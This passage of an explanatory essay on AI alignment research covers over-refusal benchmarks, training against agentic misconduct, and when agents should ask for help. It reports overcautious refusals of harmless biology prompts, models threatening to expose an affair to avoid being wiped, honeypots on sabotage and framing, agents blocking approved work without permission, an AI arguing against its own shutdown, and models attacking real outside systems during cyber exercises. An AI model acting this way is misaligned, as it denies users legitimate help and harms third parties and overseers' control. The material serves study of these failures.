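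FalseReject's prompts may be closer to real harm. Or developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in XSTest, which have been public for years. The models would then have learned which familiar prompts are safe without learning what makes a prompt safe. Neither set of figures can show which explanation is right. A fairer comparison would use new prompts that match XSTest's in difficulty but share none of its wording.

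Some over-refusal comes from separate filters, which better training of the model would not fix. On OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of difficult but safe prompts, Jordan found that Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, while a separate filter blocked 17.4%. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing in the whole benchmark, so refusal is not inevitable. Anthropic may have decided that turning away some biologists does less harm than helping one attacker, in which case the refusals reflect a policy on the topic rather than confusion about words.

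### Explaining a refusal without the stock apology

Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the replies in the training data, which usually begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the replies. The table shows how often each copy answered safe XSTest prompts and how often it complied with harmful requests from two other collections.

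| Form of the training replies | Safe prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

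Removing the stock refusal made the model far more willing to answer safe questions, but it also led to a few more harmful answers. The reasons worked best when they named the action, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "this kind of behavior is illegal." Naming the action shows the model which feature of the request made it harmful.

However, adding a reason to a stock refusal worked slightly worse than the refusal alone. Similarly, in the cube experiments with ReCouPLe, naming the right feature was not enough while the model could still use the wrong one. A fixed opening apparently lets the model learn a shortcut, producing the same first words whenever a prompt contains a risky word. The polite opening had nearly the same effect as the refusal, although it expresses no objection.

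In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to replies whose request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to take a good photo, down from 88%. The answer rates for questions containing the other words mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the rate for "money" fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word the researchers chose, and to 36% when they chose "money" itself, so the effect was not always specific to the chosen word.

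OpenAI's safe-completion training also avoids stock refusals, but does so by grading what a reply would enable. With either approach, the model no longer has to decide whether to refuse from the wording of a request alone. Neither approach shows how a model will behave when it comes across an opportunity for misconduct without having been asked for anything harmful.

### How Anthropic trained against blackmail

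Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced that problem in 2025. Its researchers had put models in fictional situations as *agents*, able to send emails and use other tools without a person approving each step. In one situation, the model found out from company emails that an executive called Kyle was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

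In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three such temptations, which they call honeypots: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

They suspected a gap in the model's training. Most of its safety examples were chats in which a person asked for something harmful and the model had no tools. In unfamiliar kinds of situations, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

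To reduce misconduct, the researchers trained the model on situations much like the test. They generated thousands of new honeypots and kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted, which left about 10,000 transcripts containing 30 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Training on these examples of the right behaviour reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

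The researchers then generated new replies by giving the model temporary instructions, for example that it was deeply opposed to deception and should leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model still resisted temptation, but it also discussed its ethical obligations. In one of the original replies, it had rejected sabotage after a long analysis, mainly of the task and its goals. In a new one, it explained that changing performance records would be falsification, then looked for a legitimate way to object. Training on the new replies reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

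The most surprising result came from data that look much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, but the AI itself faces no temptation and takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude takes the problem seriously but declines to pick a new limit. It says people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up oversight.

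Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. This is stronger evidence that it had learned something general. The company's released models are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

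| Training data | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None added (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and gives ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the replies | 19% |

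The last two rows show the effect of skipping steps in preparing the advice. Claude first wrote a scenario based on a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the user's question to make it more realistic and drafted a reply under temporary instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Skipping the revision of the question made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewrite removed most of the benefit.

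So advice about dilemmas doesn't work merely because it is unlike the test, or because it is about ethics. The content of the replies matters a great deal. ("Reasons" here means the explanation given to the user, since the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning in all these data sets.)

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles without example conversations, by training models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains why. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in the models they tested. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by contrast, discusses whether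 models might learn to misbehave from documents that depict misaligned AI.

### Evidence for covering more situations

The same study contains evidence that appearance matters too. Anthropic's older safety training consisted mostly of plain chats containing a harmful request. The researchers added tool definitions to some of these chats and made the developer's standing instructions more varied, but left the user's request unchanged. The tools were of no use in answering it. Misconduct in the honeypot tests then fell faster during training. Since the tools gave the model no reason to behave well, the natural explanation is that the training now looked more like the situations in which the model would act as an agent.

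The effect was small, and the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Some of the new instructions described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. These could have taught the model something about when an excuse does not justify helping, rather than only changing how the examples looked.

The table also contains evidence for look-alike examples. According to Kutasov and colleagues, a model with temporary instructions to behave ethically wrote both the honeypot replies and the advice, but only the advice went through a final rewrite. Without that rewrite, training on advice left misconduct at 19%, while training on honeypot replies with ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Resemblance to the test may therefore have helped a lot when the replies were of roughly comparable quality. However,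 the honeypot dataset was also about ten times larger, which could explain some of the difference.

One missing experiment is to train a model on 3 million tokens of honeypots whose replies had received the same final rewrite as those in the advice data. If this also reduced misconduct to 1%, the rewritten replies, rather than the unusual setting, would explain the advice data's efficiency. The advice data might still do better on the broader assessment, which a developer should care about more than the score on three known tests.

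Practice on cases can also generalise when training rewards the right qualities. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the areas covered in training, and kept the improvement under adversarial pressure. They learned from rewards for their own replies instead of copying finished examples. The weak result from Anthropic's first honeypot data may therefore be due more to copying replies that merely avoid misconduct than to practising on realistic cases.

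### A test with boxed answers

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried Anthropic's idea on small open models. In the simplest experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy. They wanted the habit to carry over to every subject.

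After training on examples alone, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. It boxed 94.5% when each training reply began with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box. This sentence is closer to a rule than to the ethical explanations in Anthropic's data, because it gives no reason for boxing answers. It specifies how widely the behaviour applies, which the examples left open, much as TidyBot's written summaries specified which feature of the clothes mattered.

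A control complicates that explanation. When the researchers replaced the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to the new questions. Rates across the filler sentences ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, but Kim and Kim's polite opening suggests one. In both experiments, a fixed sentence came before the behaviour in all the relevant training replies. If a model learns to begin with that sentence on new subjects too, the behaviour may follow. This would spread wanted behaviour, such as boxed answers, as well as unwanted behaviour, such as needless refusals. But it can't fully explain the boxing, because the rule worked much better than any filler, and transfer remained strong when the rule appeared at varying points in the reply.

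Two richer experiments were closer to Anthropic's. In one, the researchers trained models to take animal welfare seriously when giving advice on topics such as food and pest control. Some training replies explained the concern for animals, while others made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. The models trained on the explanations showed more concern for animals on new questions. A similar experiment with an AI that argues against its own shutdown had the same result, so training on reasons can also extend undesirable behaviour to new situations.

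The researchers also tested whether such lessons last. They took two models that another team had trained on Claude's answers to follow a set of principles. One of the models had first been trained on documents about those principles. The researchers then trained both models further on harmless, unrelated material. At the worst point, the model trained only on answers had lost 88% of its improvement on misconduct tests, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

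### Better reasons or better replies

Anthropic's results fit the view that models generalise better from examples that include reasons than from examples that only show actions, but the replies with reasons may also have been better in other ways. A model that rereads and rewrites its replies could make them clearer, more careful and more attentive to the user. Training on better replies might improve behaviour generally, with the ethical explanations contributing little.

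To separate these possibilities, researchers could have the same model write two versions of every reply, equal in length and polish and with the same recommendation. One version would give an ethical reason, such as keeping the records honest, and the other a practical one, such as the risk of getting caught. They could then train a separate model on each version and test both in situations where misconduct would be effective and hard to detect. If the two behaved equally well, the quality of the replies would be the better explanation. If only the model trained on ethical reasons resisted misconduct, the reasons must have mattered.

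The animal welfare experiment came close to making this comparison, but it measured how much concern the model *expressed*. A model trained on many sentences about animal suffering will probably write more of them, whether or not it has learned to act on the concern. Anthropic's honeypots measure actions, so making the same comparison with them would be more informative.

Another possibility is that training taught the models to recognise tests. A model trained on thousands of honeypots might learn that a convenient secret in someone's email is probably a trap. The models in the main experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so they can't have learned those scenarios then, but they could still detect that a situation looks staged. The advice data should be less likely to teach this, because in it the user faces the temptation, not the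 model. The better score on the broader assessment is also evidence against this explanation, although that assessment itself uses artificial situations.

A direct check would use pairs of scenarios with the same temptation, one with the usual signs of a test and one built to look like ordinary work. A model that had only learned to spot tests would behave worse in the realistic version, whereas one that had learned the reasons for good behavior should behave the same in both. Running this check on models trained on honeypots and models trained on advice would show which kind of data is more likely to teach a model only to spot tests.

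*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, partial answer for newer Claude models. It describes a search for new situations that would make models misbehave. In one, a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Five Claude models each blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. The models told the team what they had done and rarely mentioned that the situation might be a test. The objection in these runs was a moral one about the welfare of the AI system in the experiment, so a model that takes ethical reasons seriously can still give them too much weight against a person's decision.

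## When to ask or defer instead of extrapolating

A similarity measure produces an answer for every new situation, even one unlike anything people have rated. In that case, a system may do better to *defer*, which means handing the decision to a person or waiting to act until someone answers. But asking every time would make the ratings useless, so the system needs a way to tell when a prediction is too weak to act on.

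### How a confident score can hide a new situation

The weighted average of ratings doesn't show when a new case is far from all the rated ones. In the diary example, a case at distance 1 from the approved action and 3 from the disapproved one scored +0.76. A case at distances 6 and 8 gets the same score. The total weight behind the score is 0.418 in the near case and 0.0028 in the far one, about 150 times smaller, but dividing by the total weight removes this difference from the score.

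A *Gaussian process* keeps that information. It is a kernel method that returns a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. Before it has any ratings, it gives every situation an expected score of 0 and a variance of 1. Each rating then pulls the expected scores of similar situations towards itself and shrinks their variance. Let k₁ and k₂ be the new case's similarity to the approved and the disapproved action, and let p be the similarity between those two actions. If the ratings are +1 and −1 and contain no noise, then

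expected score = (k₁ − k₂) / (1 − p)

variance = 1 − (k₁² + k₂² − 2p k₁k₂) / (1 − p²)

In the table, similarity is again exp(−distance), and the two rated actions are 4 apart. The last column gives the probability that the user would approve (a true score above zero).

| Distances to the approved and disapproved action | Weighted average | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of approval |
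|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 3.9 | +0.96 | +0.90 | 0.43 | 98% |
| 1 and 3 | +0.76 | +0.32 | 0.93 | 64% |
| 6 and 8 | +0.76 | +0.002 | 1.00 | 50% |

The Gaussian process gives even odds for the far case, which is right when the ratings contain no information about it. Even the middle case is much less certain than +0.76 suggested.

But the variance depends only on similarities, so a bad similarity measure makes it misleading. If the distances come from camera images, the recipe notebook might lie at distance 0.1 from the diary, and the process would assign a 98% probability that the user objects to opening the notebook. A freshly painted kitchen might count as new even though nothing the user cares about has changed.

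### Weighing an error against an interruption

Uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to ask. A simple rule is to ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of interrupting

Suppose an interruption causes the user 1 point of annoyance, and opening something private by mistake causes 20. The assistant should then ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%. If it acted on the predicted approval in the three cases in the table, its chances of error would be 2%, 36% and 50%, and the expected annoyance would be 0.4, 7.2 and 10 points. It should go ahead in the first case and ask in the other two. If putting a sock in the wrong drawer causes only 0.5 points of annoyance, the expected annoyance is at most 0.25 points even when the robot has no idea where the sock goes, so it should guess.

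A system should also ask only when the answer could change what it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that asks only if it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its next actions. An assistant that doesn't know whether its user prefers Monday or Tuesday has no reason to ask if the dentist is free only on Tuesday.

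### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule assumes that later successes can make up for losses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that standard theories of learning make a similar assumption. Under these theories, an agent succeeds if its average loss per step falls towards zero, however many mistakes it makes.

An agent avoids irreparable harm only if it gets through every step safely, so the chances of getting through each step multiply. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding catastrophe. The total risk can grow even as the average risk per step falls. Suppose an agent that will take T steps keeps the risk at each step to 1/√T. Over 100 steps, the average risk is 10% and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 38,000. Over 10,000 steps, the average risk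 is only 1%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero.

Trial and error doesn't work when a mistake can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever. An agent that tries one to find out can't go back, but a person who knows the answer can tell it which action to choose.

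The 2024 paper models this mathematically. In each round, the agent faces a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the agent's own.

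To use the mentor's past answers in new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and x′ is another situation. The left side is the change in risk in x from copying the mentor's action from x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, copying adds at most 2 percentage points of risk. The mentor may still act differently in two nearby situations, as long as copying the action from one to the other does little harm.

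### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent can fail if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In some environments, its regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Situations lie at random on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by coin toss, is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.005% in the middle, the most that local generalization allows if L is 1. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions and learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each mistake carries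 an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%, but after that many the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe. Ten thousand well-placed questions would have removed the danger here, but the theorem allows the number of sections to grow with the number of rounds.

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which a class of patterns can assign every possible combination of two actions. Suppose the mentor opens everything below some level of privacy and nothing above it. The class of such cut-off rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off allows opening the more private of two objects but not the less private one. The class of coin-toss patterns has a VC dimension of 10,000.

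Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Their proof requires that local generalization holds and that the agent knows a class of patterns containing the mentor's. It also requires either that the class has a finite VC dimension and situations don't cluster too heavily in any small region, or that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity. In the second case, the result holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

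The algorithm has two parts. The first makes mistakes rare. It keeps a weight for every candidate pattern, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of patterns that don't match the mentor's answer. It then picks a pattern according to the weights and proposes that pattern's action. The second part limits the harm from each mistake. It finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor.

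The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question can take a very long time to approach zero. If we ignore constants and slower-growing factors, the number of questions over T rounds grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, the agent would ask in 10% of rounds with one dimension and 72% with ten. The 2025 paper, which extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards, lowers these figures to about 3% and 53%. The paper acknowledges that the method isn't ready for practical use, and suggests that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could reduce the questions considerably.

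### Knowing when to ask requires a similarity measure

Without local generalization, an agent can make fatal mistakes even when its mentor follows a simple pattern. Plaut and colleagues describe a line divided into sections, where the mentor takes the same action in every section except one. The agent doesn't know which section is the exception, and any mismatch with the mentor is fatal. If there are 10,000 sections and the agent can ask 100 questions, it has at least a 99% chance of never asking in the exceptional section. Over a million rounds, it will land there about 100 times.

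A system that can ask for help therefore still has to judge similarity. An agent that mistakes the recipe notebook for a familiar kind of diary won't ask about it, and the opposite mistake would lead it to open a new diary without asking.

In the 2024 paper, the agent must be able to compute how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one, an ability the 2025 paper calls a "nearest-neighbor distance oracle". An embedding in which local generalization holds must exist, but the agent does not need to know it or L. The agent also never has to compare two past situations with each other or know what the dimensions mean. It only checks whether the nearest distance exceeds a threshold, so in principle a reliable yes-or-no test of familiarity would be enough.

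The test requires much less than a full similarity measure, but it still has to be right about the cases that matter. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-ray spots, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for an encoding that treats size as a single number. The researchers reply that a more nuanced encoding would place the two spots far apart. This preserves the assumption, but the oracle then has to reflect the importance of 3 mm, which a newcomer to radiology wouldn't know. They concede that their algorithm relies on perfect distances and that this is like requiring a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has.

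### An agent that ran past the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well an imperfect detector works. They used CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to ignore it and keep running right. The researchers let the agent ask a second agent, which had trained with the coin in varying places, what move to make next. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

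Five methods had the agent ask for help when its probabilities for its next move suggested uncertainty. All five got the coin more often than an agent without help. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking the same number of questions at random moments worked significantly better. The researchers then tried a novelty detector, using either the raw screen or the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did better than the first five methods but no better than random asking.

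Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels themselves, which a developer couldn't normally do, to find out what was possible. Each learned when to hand control to the expert, and both performed far better than the earlier methods. The program that used the raw screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal representation and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin.

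Outcome-based similarity risks discarding features that matter later. An encoder such as VIBES helps a robot by discarding whatever doesn't affect its reward, like the wallpaper. In CoinRun's training levels, running right always worked, so such an encoder could discard the coin too. A detector that relies on the encoder's representation can't register when a discarded feature starts to matter. A safer design would probably keep a second, less selective representation just for detecting novelty, though it would also raise more false alarms.

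### Asking when rival reward models disagree

Another approach is to keep several explanations of the same ratings and ask when their predictions differ. The diary example has three reward models, based on the open diary, privacy and the finished task. All three give a high score to asking for the user's free times and booking a plumber, so the assistant can go ahead. They score case X (diary opened unasked, dentist booked) and case Y (recipe notebook opened) differently, so it should ask about both. If the user says no to X, that rules out the model based on finished tasks. If the user then says yes to Y, only the privacy model remains. The assistant can also use these disagreements to choose the questions that will teach it the most.

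Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a related idea to rewards that designers write by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and keeps other rewards that would explain it equally well. If a robot's designer thought only of grass and dirt, the written reward provides no evidence about lava, so the possible rewards assign it different values. A cautious robot plans for the unfavourable ones and takes a longer route to avoid the lava. The method doesn't need anyone to answer questions, but the same caution would stop the household assistant from ever opening the recipe notebook.

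Several models can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, every reward model trained only on frontal approaches to a patient's mouth might rely on signed distance. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a method from Lee, Yao and Finn, trains several models to agree on the labelled examples but differ as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A few more labels then show which model to keep. For the feeding robot, the unlabelled examples would have to include spoons behind the patient's head. In CoinRun, they would have to include coins in the middle of a level, and the models would need a representation that includes the coin.

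### Robots with calibrated questions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. It limits how often the robot fails. In the paper's main example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

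These probabilities may be too high or too low, so the researchers correct them with *conformal prediction*. They collect 400 practice scenarios and record the probability the model gave the correct option in each. For a target success rate of about 90%, they find the highest cut-off that the correct option reached in at least 361 of the 400. (The full method adjusts this slightly to allow for an unlucky choice of practice scenarios.) Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both reach the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot acts.

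The method reduced the amount of help needed by 10% to 24% compared with earlier approaches while maintaining the target success rate. The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, although the robot then has to ask more often. But it holds only if the person answers correctly and new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones. An unrated situation of an unfamiliar kind violates the second assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so the 10% of scenarios that fail could all involve metal bowls. The basic method also treats all failures as equally serious, whereas the asking rule would require more certainty when the risk is a fire than when it is a misplaced cup.

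### How often language-model agents ask

Recent tests suggest that most language-model agents ask too rarely and are least likely to ask when a rule is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on 48 computer tasks, in 20,160 runs. Each model was combined with four *harnesses*, the software that supplies an agent with context and tools. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for information in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth.

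A run counted as a success if the agent finished the task without breaking any constraint, including ones it hadn't been told about. The agents received no replies to their questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of replies by replacing the result of each run containing a question with the same system's average result on the complete version.

| Information given | Task finished | Success | Estimated success with replies |
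|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

People often leave out rules that seem obvious to them, and it would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it had never seen. An agent will almost certainly notice a missing goal, but a task with a missing constraint looks complete, so the agent finishes it as usual. No runs succeeded in the last row, where a constraint was missing, so the estimated gain of 3.2 points suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of them, if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. Like the CoinRun agent, they had no sign that they needed help.

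Telling a model to ask more doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged in 84% of all cases whether a question was necessary. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how well they judged this, so a high rate doesn't prove that an agent knows when to ask.

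Asking better questions can also reduce the number needed. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. In the same paper, a model trained to ask task-relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### When stopping was the right answer

Sometimes nobody is available to answer, and the system has to decide for itself whether to stop. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four such incidents. Claude models in cybersecurity exercises had been told that everything was simulated, but a configuration error gave them access to the real internet, and they broke into outsiders' systems.

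An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down. It went looking for the target, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise, and stopped. Under the asking rule, it should have stopped far earlier. If abandoning an exercise loses 1 point and breaking into a stranger's system loses 1,000, even a 0.1% chance that the system is real is enough reason to stop.

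The model's estimate of that chance was distorted. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system. When the researchers showed the same evidence to a separate copy of the model, one piece at a time, the copy classed 66% that way. The model's drive to finish, or whatever in its training had the same effect, seems to have led it to mistake real systems for parts of the exercise. A developer could guard against this by having a separate model judge whether a situation is familiar, without showing it the first model's argument for carrying on.

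Whether the model stopped was also partly luck. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. When the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it always stopped. In another test, they didn't reveal that the company was real, but told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they offered the same option at the point where it had been reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of the reruns.

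Under the asking rule, permission to stop reduces the downside of deferring, but it may not help a model that misjudges the stakes or its own authority. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the situation was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Internet access was deliberate in that case, so isolating the test environment would have been a change of policy rather than the correction of an oversight.

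### What asking costs

The simple asking rule assumes that the person's answer is always right. If an answer leads to a mistake with probability q, asking reduces the chance of error only from p to q, and the rule becomes

(p − q) × cost of error > cost of interrupting

Suppose a system that acts without asking has a 10% chance of error, an error does 20 points of harm, and an interruption does 1. If the user always answers correctly, asking prevents 2 points of expected harm and is worth the interruption. If the user answers wrongly 6% of the time, asking prevents only 0.8 points and isn't worth it. Fatigue probably increases both the rate of wrong answers and the harm of interrupting, since someone who has already approved 40 requests today is less likely to read the next one and more annoyed by it. A system that asks about socks may therefore get a careless answer when it later asks about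 the diary. Designers should count that loss against every minor question.

Asking late can also do harm, and how much depends on what information is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows the average probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two rows are from short tasks with online tools, and the last is from code repair.

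| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | Supplied 90% of the way through | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input data | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraints | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

An answer about the goal is almost as good as a complete instruction if it comes early, but useless if it comes late, because the agent has already built the wrong thing. Late answers about constraints still helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer in the second half does more harm than never asking. In 300 further sessions, the agents could ask whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, too late to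 help much with goals. All three models are now about a year old.

In *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark that supplied these tasks, an AI judge assessed the trials in which the same models asked questions. It found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its trials, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, the judge found too little questioning in 26% of trials overall and 48% among failed tasks. Harder tasks may cause both the poor questions and the failures, so this doesn't prove that better questions would have prevented the failures.

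Waiting can itself be dangerous, so an assistant should not always treat inaction as the safe choice. If the user has collapsed and the diary holds the doctor's number, the assistant should open it at once. While waiting for an answer, a system should continue where possible with actions that are easy to undo, and hold back only those that depend on the answer.

A person can answer confidently and still be mistaken. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent's performance against its mentor's, so an agent that learns perfectly from a reckless mentor has no regret and may still cause a catastrophe. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. In everyday cases, the system can sometimes ask a better question. The owner who believes that a cactus needs water every day will say yes if the robot asks whether to water it. If the robot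 instead asks whether the owner wants the plant to stay healthy, the owner can answer correctly, and the robot can work out the watering itself.
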